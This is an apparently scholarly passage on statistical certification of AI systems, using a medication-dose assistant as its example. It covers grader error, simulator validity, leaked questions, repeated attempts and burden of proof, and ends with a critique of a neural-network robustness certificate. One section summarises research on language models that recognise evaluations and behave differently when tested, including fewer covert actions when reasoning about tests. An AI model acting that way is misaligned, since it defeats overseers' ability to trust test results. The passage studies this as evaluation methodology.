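The correction works poorly for strict limits. With 80% coverage and 1% false alarms, the grader flags 1.079% of answers from a dose assistant at the limit and 1% from a perfect one, a gap of 0.079 percentage points. Even if the company knew both error rates exactly, a perfect assistant would need about 46,000 questions for an even chance of passing. If the company estimated the false-alarm rate from 1,000 safe answers, the uncertainty in that estimate alone would be four times the gap. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a limit of 25%, where the gap is much larger. For the dose assistant, having people review every flagged answer is more practical.

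In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the grader passes uncertain cases to a human and has a guaranteed maximum error rate on the rest. That guarantee may be of little use when failures are rare. If the assistant fails at the limit of 1 in 1,000 answers, a grader that approves everything is wrong only 1 time in 1,000, yet it catches no dangerous answers. The assessor needs a separate figure for missed failures.

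Adding graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. Two graders that each catch 80% of failures would together catch 96% if their errors were independent. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer as another AI judge on 73 of that judge's 84 confident errors. Repeated verdicts from one grader are also correlated, so *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the design effect to discount them.

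*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that relying on learned evaluators can create dependencies that invalidate a certificate. For example, if the company trains the assistant to satisfy a grader, the dangerous answers that remain will tend to be ones that grader misses. A different grader or a person should therefore mark the test.

### Results from a simulator

A test in a simulator bounds the rate of simulated failures. To get from there to real ones, let *d* be the share of cases in which the real system fails but the simulated one doesn't. Then

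> real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *d*

Engineers can estimate *d* by running the same cases in the simulator and in reality. But 300 paired runs without such a disagreement show only that *d* is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 real runs, as many as testing the real system directly would take. A simulator can therefore replace real trials only if there are other reasons to trust it.

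Known physical laws can supply some of that trust. Littlewood and Strigini describe a missile simulator that combines the laws of ballistics with measured distributions of wind and turbulence. Engineers can validate such a simulator piece by piece. For a driverless car, they could compare simulated stopping distances with measured ones on wet and dry roads, then do the same for the camera images and the behaviour of other drivers. They should use measurements that nobody used to tune the simulator, and compare whole distributions, since two sets of stopping distances can have the same average and very different extremes. For this they could use the Kolmogorov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which Littlewood and Strigini describe for checking generated inputs.

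These comparisons can still miss something that the simulator leaves out. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a simulator runs slower than real time, so messages reach the control software one at a time. In real operation, several may arrive together, and the software has to choose between them. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the simulator's developers may misunderstand the plant in the same way as the software's developers, in which case testing can't reveal the resulting fault. A separate team should therefore build the simulator, and testers should replay any real incidents they have on record. The dose assistant's simulated patients need similar checks against real conversations.

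### Leaked questions

Even a good sample of real questions loses its value if the developer or the model has already seen it. Feng and colleagues mention such contamination as one reason scores on public test sets can mislead. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 dose questions were in the assistant's training data with reference answers. Safe answers to these 500 are little evidence of how safely the assistant would answer new questions, and the other 2,500 support a weaker upper bound of 0.12%.

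If test questions have leaked into training, the assistant may fail less often on old questions than on newly written ones of the same kind, but with so few failures this comparison often can't show whether a leak occurred. Testers might also give the assistant the first half of a question and see if it completes the rest word for word. Preventing leaks is more reliable than detecting them, which is one reason Nessler and colleagues require testers to draw new questions after training. If the assistant runs on the company's own servers, the company receives every question during the test, so a repeat test needs a new sample.

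### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested even if every question is new to it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose authors include UK government researchers, describes how this can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects an evaluation, or badly because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

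Models can often tell tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though less well than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use internal activations to partly distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

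Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment that measured the "compliance gap", the difference in how often a model complied with requests under different conditions. Only 5 of 25 models had a gap of more than 1%. The paper also cites 2026 research in which awareness that models expressed in words had little effect. But *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and that removing this reasoning could increase them. For the dose assistant, a gap of 1% would be ten times the acceptable failure rate, so experiments that only rule out larger gaps offer little reassurance.

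Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that recognises a test and adopts a single strategy for all of it. Its answers can then reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does. This is close to the case where trials are perfectly correlated and a run without failures proves little, however long it is.

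Testers can make it harder for the model to recognize a test by taking questions from recent real use, keeping the misspellings, and sending them through the ordinary product from many accounts at ordinary times of day. They can also train a classifier to distinguish the test questions from real ones. If it succeeds, the model probably could too, and the testers should remove the differences that reveal the test. If it fails, the model may still detect a difference that the classifier missed. The most direct check is to grade a random sample of answers from real use and compare their failure rate with the test result, but this is possible only once the product has users.

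### Records to demand

Littlewood and Strigini recommend recording at least the inputs and outputs of failed trials. An assessor also needs those records for the trials marked as successful, because any failure that the oracle missed will be among them. The assessor should have someone independent mark a random sample again.

| Record | What the assessor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The source of every case, with the sampling code and its random seeds | Whether the trials were separate draws, and how many shared a patient, template or original question |
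| Every input, output and verdict, in order and with the time | Whether failures cluster, and whether the totals are correct |
| Every trial that someone discarded or repeated, with the reason | Whether failures disappeared from the count |
| The model version, settings and system prompt for each trial | Whether the system changed during the test |
| Restarts, stored memory and full conversation histories | Whether one trial could have affected the next |
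| The marking instructions, and the results on planted failures and known safe answers | The oracle's coverage and false-alarm rate |
| Each overturned verdict, with the reviewer's name and reasons | Whether the reviewer dismissed real failures as false alarms |
| The simulator's version and its comparisons with real measurements | Whether simulated results apply to the real system |
| The date of each question, who had access to it, and when training ended | Whether questions could have leaked |
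| A comparison of test questions with real ones, and any output that mentions a test | Whether the model could have recognised the test |
| All earlier tests of the same system, including unfinished ones | Whether the company kept testing until it passed |

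## What a pass and a fail each establish

If the records are in order and the dose assistant has answered all 2,995 questions without a dangerous answer, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. An assistant with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. This doesn't imply a 95% probability that the assistant meets the limit.

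### Confidence and probability

The probability that a passing assistant meets the limit also depends on which assistants companies submit. Suppose 1,000 companies each submit one assistant. 900 of the assistants have a failure rate just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the other 100 have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. About 45 of the 900 bad assistants pass by luck, and about 74 of the 100 good ones pass. The regulator therefore approves about 119 assistants, and 38% of them exceed the limit. The test still works as designed, because 95% of the bad assistants fail it.

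| Share of submitted assistants just above the limit | Share of approved assistants above the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 87% |

These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because every bad assistant in them has a failure rate just above the limit, where it is most likely to pass. If the 900 bad assistants failed twice as often as the limit allows, only about 2 would pass, and they would make up 3% of the approved ones. Raising the confidence level to 99%, which takes 4,603 questions, would also reduce the share of bad assistants among those approved, from 38% to about 12%.

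Careful writers also mistake confidence for the probability that a system meets its requirement. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. Liu, Zhi and colleagues (2024) correctly define the guarantee of *PROSAC*, a method for certifying that image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering, as a cap on the probability of declaring an unsafe model safe. They then restate it "more loosely" as a probability that the model's risk is below the limit.

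Salako and Zhao distinguish the two ideas. A probability for the system at hand, called a *posterior probability*, requires a prior. In the example above, the prior comes from the 900 bad and 100 good assistants. A company that wants to announce a 95% probability has to state its prior and defend it.

### How the test affects who applies

The mix of applicants depends partly on the test itself. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) consider drug companies that know whether their drug works and can pay 10 million dollars for a trial. The trial leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth 100 million dollars, a company with a useless drug would lose 5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth 1 billion, the same company would gain 40 million on average. With 20 useless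 drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. Cutting the approval rate for useless drugs to 0.5% would make the trial unprofitable for that company again.

Testing a bad dose assistant in the hope that it passes can cost less, because the company can stop at the first dangerous answer. An assistant whose failure rate is at the limit answers about 950 questions per attempt on average. If a pharmacist costs 80 dollars an hour and takes five minutes to check each answer, an attempt costs about 6,300 dollars. With a 5% chance of passing, an attempt is profitable on average if approval is worth more than about 127,000 dollars.

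Real applicants are less sure of their products than the applicants in the example. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) points out that high profits also encourage trials of drugs whose effectiveness is uncertain, which raises the regulator's rate of false approvals. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model how the regulator's threshold changes both who applies and what they report, and check the model against public data on drug approvals.

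### What a fail establishes

Now suppose the assistant gives one dangerous answer in 2,995. It fails the test, even though the observed rate of 0.00033 is a third of the limit. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the true rate, each at 95% confidence.

| Dangerous answers in 2,995 | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | The assistant meets the limit |
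| 1 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 | 0.0016 | Neither |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 | Neither |
| 6 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 | 0.0040 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 | 0.0044 | The assistant exceeds the limit |

If the assistant gives one to six dangerous answers, the company hasn't demonstrated compliance and the regulator hasn't demonstrated a violation. The lower bound exceeds the limit only if there are seven or more. A newspaper that reported "assistant found unsafe" after a single failure would go beyond the evidence, and so would a company that advertised its observed rate of 1 in 3,000 as proof that it deserved to pass.

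The chance that an assistant that fails the test meets the limit depends on the mix of applicants, just as it does for one that passes. If 900 of the 1,000 assistants had a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other 100 were just above the limit, about 233 good assistants and 95 bad ones would fail the test, so most of the rejected assistants would meet the limit. The regulator can still refuse them all, because its rule requires companies to demonstrate compliance.

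### Who has to prove what

A regulator could adopt the opposite rule and allow every assistant onto the market unless the test demonstrates a violation. With 2,995 questions, the company could then sell any assistant that gave six or fewer dangerous answers.

| True failure rate | Chance of approval if the company must show compliance | Chance of approval unless the regulator shows a violation |
|---|---|---|
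| 0.0001 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0005 | 22% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 97% |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 61% |
| 0.003 | 0.01% | 21% |

Both rules use 95% confidence and the same questions, yet an assistant that fails twice as often as the limit allows has a 1 in 400 chance of approval under one rule and a 61% chance under the other. A regulation that requires only that an assistant be "tested at 95% confidence" therefore leaves out whether approval requires evidence that the failure rate is below the limit, or rejection requires evidence that it is above.

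The two rules also give the company different incentives. If it must show compliance, it has a reason to collect more data, because 30 questions can never be enough. It gains from a short test if the regulator must show a violation. An assistant that gave a dangerous answer to 1 question in 100 would get through 30 questions without a failure 74% of the time.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shifted the burden of proof to the discharger in one of its tests for wastewater. Laboratories compare how organisms fare in wastewater and in a clean control. Under the older approach, analysts assume that the wastewater is harmless and declare it toxic only if the organisms do significantly worse than the controls. EPA's *Module 6* (2024), part of a training course, explains an alternative in which analysts assume that the wastewater is toxic. The discharger has to show that the organisms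 do at least 80% as well as the controls in acute tests, or 75% as well in chronic ones. Noisy measurements, which helped the discharger under the older approach, now count against it, so EPA expects dischargers to produce better data.

The switch also swaps the two kinds of error. The older approach limited the chance of judging harmless wastewater toxic to 5% but set no formal limit on the chance of missing toxic wastewater. The new approach limits both, and sets the limit on missing toxic wastewater for each type of test according to what laboratories routinely achieve. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, a conference paper, nevertheless argues that presuming toxicity increases the risk of false permit violations.

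For the dose assistant, the company should bear the burden of proof because it controls the product and can pay for more test questions, whereas patients can't easily tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. Some good assistants may fail as a result, but the company can reduce that risk by planning a longer test.

The opposite rule makes more sense when a regulator wants to punish a company or accuse it of breaking the law. One dangerous answer in 2,995 would be weak grounds for a fine, even though it may be enough reason to withhold approval.

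### Repeated attempts

The 5% chance of a false pass applies to each test. If an assistant at the limit takes ten tests, each with new questions, its chance of passing at least one is

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A company that kept retrying until it passed would need 20 attempts on average. Since it could stop each attempt at the first failure, this would take about 19,000 questions in total, or roughly 1,600 hours of a pharmacist's time.

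Hidden attempts make the regulator's approvals much less trustworthy. In the earlier example of 900 assistants just above the limit and 100 good ones, suppose every company can try up to ten times and report only a pass. About 361 bad assistants and almost all the good ones would then get approval, so 78% of the approved assistants would exceed the limit instead of 38%. The regulator couldn't tell from a certificate whether the assistant had passed on its first attempt.

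Drug manufacturers have used a similar tactic when a batch failed a chemical test. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls it "testing into compliance" and says inspectors have found firms doing it. The guidance tells firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance and to report every result, including failures. A firm may invalidate a failed result only if it can document a testing error that could reasonably have caused it. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, a 1993 court decision against Barr Laboratories already required companies to investigate a failed result before retesting.

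The FDA allows a firm to release a batch after an unexplained failure. In its example, a batch must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose. The first measurement is 89.5%, seven retests give about 99%, and a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch. Since all eight measurements come from the same well-mixed sample, the retests suggest that the first was a mistake.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to a language model. If the assistant answers a question dangerously once and then safely seven times, some users who ask that question will still receive the dangerous answer. The company may overturn the verdict only by showing that the answer was safe or that the tester made an error, such as sending the question to the wrong model.

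### Retesting after a repair

After a fail, the company will usually want to repair the assistant and test it again. Suppose the assistant has 100 separate faults, each of which comes up in 1 question in 50,000, so that its failure rate is 0.002. The company finds six of them in the test and fixes them. If it repeats the old 2,995 questions, the repaired assistant will probably answer them all safely, but its failure rate has only fallen to 0.00188. On 2,995 new questions, it would have about a 1 in 280 chance of passing.

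Daniels and Tudor make the same distinction for hours of running. If a program runs for 10,000 hours without a failure, engineers have good reason to expect another 10,000 hours without one. If a program fails ten times in that period and engineers fix each fault, it also ends with no known faults, but they should expect new ones in the next 10,000 hours.

The regulator therefore needs fresh questions to test a repaired assistant, and can use the old ones only to check the repair. The regulator also has to decide whether to treat the retest as the first test of a new product or as another test of the old one. It is effectively another test of the old one if the repair changed little. A regulator usually can't tell how much the repair changed, so the safe choice is to count it that way.

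A system can also get worse over a series of updates that each pass a test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules for approving a series of changes to medical AI. One simple rule approves an update if tests show that it is better than the current version on at least one measure and no more than slightly worse on the others. Suppose each update to the dose assistant refuses fewer questions but raises the rate of dangerous answers by 0.0002, the most the rule permits. Five updates would then raise that rate from 0.0003 to 0.0013, even if every comparison was correct. Researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*, a term from drug development, and it occurred regularly in simulations of simple approval rules.

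Comparing every update with the fixed limit prevents that kind of decline, but false passes still accumulate. If a company submits 20 updates that are all just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Feng, Emerson and Simon adapt *alpha-investing*, which gives the company a budget of permitted error. Each test uses up part of the budget, and each approval restores some. The company must also test on newly collected data. In their simulations, which assumed an unchanging patient population, such rules limited bio-creep without blocking many useful updates.

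### Choosing the best of several versions

A company can also make its ten attempts at once by testing ten versions and submitting the best. If all ten have failure rates at the limit and fail independently, the chance that at least one has a clean run is again 40%. The chance is lower if the versions are similar, because they tend to fail on the same questions. Ten identical copies would have no more chance than one.

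Language-model developers test many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best score. In its simulation of a model family averaging 1,200 points, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, start with a case where Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release. An outsider can't know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before luck could explain its published lead. The answer depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. Across their scenarios, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They advise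 using the lowest correlation between any two variants instead of the average, because a single unusual variant gives the company another chance of a lucky score.

A regulator can ask the same question about a clean run of *n* dose questions. Whatever the correlation, the result remains valid at 95% confidence if the number of attempts was at most

> 0.05 / (1 − δ)ⁿ

The test needs 2,995 questions if one attempt is allowed, 5,296 if ten are allowed, and 6,905 if fifty are allowed. Using about 2.3 times as many questions can therefore compensate for up to 49 undisclosed failed attempts.

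### Corrections for several tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α among the attempts as it did among groups of patients. If ten attempts are allowed, an assistant must answer 5,296 questions without a failure to pass any one of them. In the population of 900 bad and 100 good assistants, the share of approved assistants whose failure rate is above the limit falls from 78% to 31%.

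If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the regulator can set the permitted error at 2.5% for the first attempt and halve it for each one after that. The total then never exceeds 5%, and each attempt needs about 693 more questions than the last. The first three need 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 questions.

When the company has several versions ready before the test, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a better method. For each version, the tester starts from the hypothesis that its failure rate exceeds the limit and computes a *p-value*, the probability that a version exactly at the limit would have as few failures as this one did, or fewer. The method then certifies a set of versions, and the chance that the set includes any version whose failure rate exceeds the limit is at most α. The company may choose any certified version, for instance the one that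 refuses the fewest questions, even if it measured the refusals in the same test.

*Fixed-sequence testing* is an alternative to dividing α among the versions, and it often needs fewer questions. Suppose the assistant has ten settings that make it more or less cautious. Before seeing any results, the company orders them from most to least cautious. It then tests each setting in turn at the full 5% and stops at the first fail. The company can certify a bad setting only if the first bad setting in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each setting needs 2,995 questions, compared with 5,296 if the company divides α by ten.

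But one unlucky failure ends the sequence. If the most cautious setting has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the company has a 26% chance of certifying nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points and divide α among them.

These corrections work only if the tester knows about every attempt. The regulator can require companies to register each test before the first question, stating the version, the number of questions and the pass rule. It can also count an abandoned test as a fail. Someone outside the company should draw and keep the questions. The regulator then needs to count only official tests, because a version whose failure rate is at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing on fresh questions, however many private tests the company ran first and however lucky the version was in them.

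Another approach is to make repeated attempts unprofitable. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, let the company stop whenever it likes but tie its reward to the strength of the evidence. The betting ratio from the sequential test can serve as the measure. Suppose entry costs 50,000 dollars. The regulator lets the company earn up to 100,000 dollars once the ratio reaches 5, and another 600,000 once it reaches 20. An assistant at or above the limit has at most a 1 in 5 chance of reaching the lower mark and a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the higher one, so its expected earnings are at most

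> 100,000/5 + 600,000/20 = 50,000 dollars

The company can't expect to profit from a bad assistant under any stopping rule, even with repeated attempts on the same terms. But few regulators can cap a company's earnings this precisely. The scheme also doesn't deter a company that wrongly believes its assistant is good.

### Doubt about the assumptions

All of these calculations assume that the questions match real use, the trials are independent and the oracle catches every failure. In *Statistical Assessment of SW*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2015) allows for the chance that some assumption is wrong. In the worst case, a system whose test was invalid fails every time, which is also the worst case when an expert may be mistaken about a failure rate.

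If an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the assumptions are wrong, the dose assistant's worst-case expected rate is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. That is 51 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the assumptions are wrong. Ten times as many safe answers would reduce the upper bound to 0.0001 but the expected rate only to 0.0501. To keep the expected rate at or below 0.002, the assessor would have to be about 99.9% sure of the assumptions.

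This calculation is optimistic in treating the 95% upper bound as certain whenever the assumptions hold, but very pessimistic in assuming that the assistant always gives dangerous answers when they don't. Such an assistant could pass only if the oracle missed every dangerous answer, and a few planted failures would reveal that. If the assessor can argue that a flaw in the test could hide a failure rate of at most 1 in 100, the expected rate is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00145.

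The 5% is itself a judgement. Drew Rae, to whom Bishop was replying, objected that the test can't show whether its own assumptions hold, so how much to doubt them is also unknown. An assessor can still give the regulator, along with the result, the probability that the test was invalid and the highest failure rate it could have missed if it was.

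## Checking a proposed certificate for AI systems

Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* offers regulators a full procedure for certifying neural networks, so an assessor can try the checks described so far on a real proposal. They illustrate the procedure with an emergency-braking system for cars and borrow aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The regulatory part of the proposal is sensible, but its statistical method can't support a claim that the failure rate is anywhere near that low.

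### Stage one: what the authority fixes

In stage one, a public authority sets two parameters before testing begins. One is the acceptable rate δ. Levy and Perl compare it with a speed limit, which implies that society tolerates the accidents that still happen at that speed. The other is the *perturbation domain* ε, the range of small changes to an input that should not change the output. These could include glare, lens scratches and electronic noise for a camera, or changes of format or wording for a text system.

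The authority has to fix the operational profile as well as the perturbation domain, because the domain doesn't determine which inputs the testers start from, and Levy and Perl weight each category of input by its share of the profile.

An assessor who looks up the original papers will find δ used in two ways. In the paper that introduced the method, δ is a confidence score, usually 60%, above which a wrong output counts as a failure. In the follow-up paper, it is a change of 0.07 in a confidence score. Neither paper uses δ to mean an acceptable failure rate.

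### Stage two: from altered images to a failure rate

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced the method for networks that sort inputs into categories. Such a network gives every category a confidence score and picks the highest. The tester starts with one image that the network classifies correctly, then follows these steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, typically 1,000, each within ε of the original.
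2. Run the network on each copy and record the *highest incorrect confidence*, which is the top score it gives to any wrong category.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test.
4. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which raises every score to a suitable power or takes its logarithm, and check again. If the scores still aren't normal, stop without a result.
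5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation, and read from the normal curve how often a score would exceed the threshold.

In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the curve gave about a 4% chance of failure. Levy and Katz call the chance of not failing, 95.91%, the robustness score.

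RoMA scores one image at a time. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended it to a whole category by averaging the scores of many images and adding a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. They tested 100 images in each of ten categories, such as cats and ships, and got average scores between 99.52% and 99.91%. Aeroplanes scored highest, but there they had concentrated on the Airbus A320, an airliner that also appears in the training data.

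The margin in that test is doubtful. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no score can fall outside, and a robustness score can be anything from 0 to 1. Levy and colleagues instead used limits five standard deviations either side of the mean, estimated from the scores. This put the chance of an error above 5 percentage points at less than 0.16% in every category. With the true limits of 0 and 1, the inequality guarantees only that the average over 100 images has at most a 61% chance of overstating robustness by more than 5 points. Reducing that bound to 1% would take 922 images.

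Even a correct margin accounts only for sampling error from the random choice of images. If RoMA underestimates every image's failure rate by 1 percentage point, the average will be 1 point too low no matter how many images the testers add.

### The case for the framework

Levy and Perl argue mainly from the needs of regulators. If δ, ε and the sampling method are public, another laboratory can repeat the test and may refute the certificate, which it could not do with a file of risk-management documents. Because the test is automatic, an authority could repeat it after each update without hiring people who understand the network's internals. The test also places the burden on the developer before release, which Levy and Perl think is better than relying on human overseers, who tend to defer to fast automated systems.

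These are good arguments, but they apply equally to a plain count of failures in randomly drawn trials. RoMA is harder to use on a proprietary product than a plain count, because it requires the confidence score for every category and many products output only a final answer. The dose assistant writes free text, so it has no list of wrong categories to score. Testers could use RoMA on it only if they turned the task into a choice among fixed answers.

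### What the validation covers

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from a comparison with *Exact Count*, an algorithm that calculates the failure rate of a small network exactly. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the algorithm, which repeatedly halves the range of inputs until a solver can prove that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the unsafe pieces gives the failure rate for inputs spread evenly over the range.

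In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) ran both methods on small networks. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six of them, all artificial.

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

RoMA's estimates were never off by more than 1 percentage point, which is good accuracy for failure rates between 10% and 95%. But no regulator would consider certifying a network that fails that often. Four of the six estimates were also too low, which is dangerous because it makes a network look safer than it is. Levy and colleagues also tested five networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA estimated their failure rates at 0.8% to 2.8%, but Exact Count didn't finish on any of them, so nobody knows how accurate those estimates are.

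Levy and Perl also cite a test on two versions of a language model that judges whether a film review is positive. The testers replaced single characters to imitate typing errors. From a sample of 500 sentences, they estimated robustness scores of 94.44% and 93.94%. When they tried every possible replacement in all 1,821 sentences, the exact scores were 94.61% and 93.84%. It is encouraging that the estimates were this close even though the confidence scores weren't normally distributed after transformation. But the test again concerns failures that happen about 1 time in 20.

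Levy and Perl accept that RoMA gives no formal guarantee when the scores aren't normal. One of their remedies is to change the perturbation domain, for instance from typing errors to synonyms. With synonyms, the scores of the two versions were normal for 82% and 75% of sentences. But this remedy would let a developer choose the domain to suit the calculation. For example, a certificate for synonyms doesn't cover the risk to patients who mistype the names of medicines.

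### What a robustness score leaves out

A robustness score measures how often small changes turn a correct output into a wrong one. The failure rate also includes inputs that the system gets wrong before anyone alters them. If *e* is the share of those inputs and *r* is the chance that an alteration spoils a correct output, then the failure rate on altered inputs satisfies

> *p* ≤ *e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

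gRoMA estimates only *r*, because it skips every image that the network misclassifies. The network in the 2023 test had an accuracy of 93.7%, so *e* was 6.3%, while *r* was below 0.5% in every category. Its failure rate could therefore be as high as 6.8%, and nearly all of that would come from images that gRoMA skipped.

Another experiment shows that stable outputs can be wrong. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a certificate that an image's label won't change under small perturbations. The certificate met its stated error rate in all 84 runs, but in one setting about 1 in 90 certified images had the wrong label.

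RoMA also doesn't count wrong outputs with a confidence below the threshold. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is that low. That may be reasonable for a pilot who has time to look out of the window. But if an emergency-braking system classifies a pedestrian as a shadow with 55% confidence, the driver has no time to respond to a warning, and RoMA still doesn't count the error.

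RoMA also excludes images that never produce normally distributed scores. In the experiment comparing ten categories, it returned a result for 90.48% of images, with an average failure probability of about 1.6%. If an assessor cautiously counted the other images as certain failures, the average would be about 11%.

### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl apply the framework to a camera system for recognising pedestrians. They divide the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, then weight the failure probability under each hazard by how often the hazard occurs. If the lens is scratched in 1 hour out of 10,000, the system could fail in 1 out of 100,000 of those hours and still stay within the limit, provided that nothing else causes a failure. Sensor noise is always present, so the failure rate under noise can't exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour. The sum leaves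 out combinations, such as glare on a scratched lens, and hazards that aren't on the list, such as a child half hidden by a parked van.

The testers then have to show that the upper bound is at most 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples this requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. It is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, even if no sample shows any risk of failure. The table compares this with an exact zero-failure test, assuming a computer that processes 1,000 images a second.

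| Limit | Samples for Hoeffding's margin alone | Time | Trials for the exact test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.3 million | 38 minutes | 4,603 | 5 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 trillion | 73 years | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 73 million years | 4.6 billion | 53 days |

The times for Hoeffding's margin are underestimates, because each gRoMA sample is a separate image that needs about 1,000 altered copies. The 53 days also leave out the time to collect the images. The exact test needs 4.6 billion of them, drawn independently from real driving, and a fleet that met a million pedestrians a day would take more than 12 years to collect that many.

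RoMA's own error is a more basic obstacle. The largest error in the comparison with Exact Count, 1 percentage point, is ten million times the limit. A normal curve gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ only when the threshold is about 6 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 scores is usually only a little more than 3 above it. The Anderson–Darling test can't check the curve where there are no scores. Suppose 1 in 10,000 altered copies has glare in a spot that completely hides the pedestrian. A run of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of including none of these, and its scores could still fit a normal curve.

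The units don't match either, because the limit is a rate per hour and gRoMA estimates the probability that an altered image produces an error. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every error counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. That would be too strict, because a car can combine successive images and most images contain no pedestrian in its path. Any conversion needs figures for these factors, which Levy and Perl don't supply.

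They also report no sample size or measured failure rate. They call the case study a structured proof of concept and list certifying a real system as an immediate priority for future work. The case study shows where the numbers would go, but it isn't evidence that a braking system could pass.

### Acknowledged limits and possible replies

Levy and Perl acknowledge several of these problems. They say that RoMA and gRoMA are academic tools without decades of industrial use, that the authority may choose a perturbation domain that misses real hazards, and that the method fails if the scores can't be made normally distributed. They also warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. This warning is hard to reconcile with their calling the upper bound "definitive". A bound has a stated confidence level only if the calculation allows for weaknesses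 that the sample missed.

They also worry that Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious that developers may have to abandon safe models. The simplest fix is to replace both the normal approximation and Hoeffding's margin with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the number of failures observed to bound the failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for certifying control software that learns by trial and error, does this for systems whose internals the tester can't see, and resets the simulator before every trial.

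Levy and Katz rejected direct counting in 2021 because misclassified copies are usually too rare. But they estimated failure probabilities ranging from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats, which are high enough to count failures directly. In the worked example they ran 10,000 copies of one image, so a failure probability of 4% would have produced about 400 failures.

Levy and Perl could also choose a larger δ, since their framework does not depend on 10⁻⁹. Aviation applies that figure to a catastrophic failure condition, not to a single image classifier. With δ set to 1 in 1,000, the exact test needs only 4,603 images.

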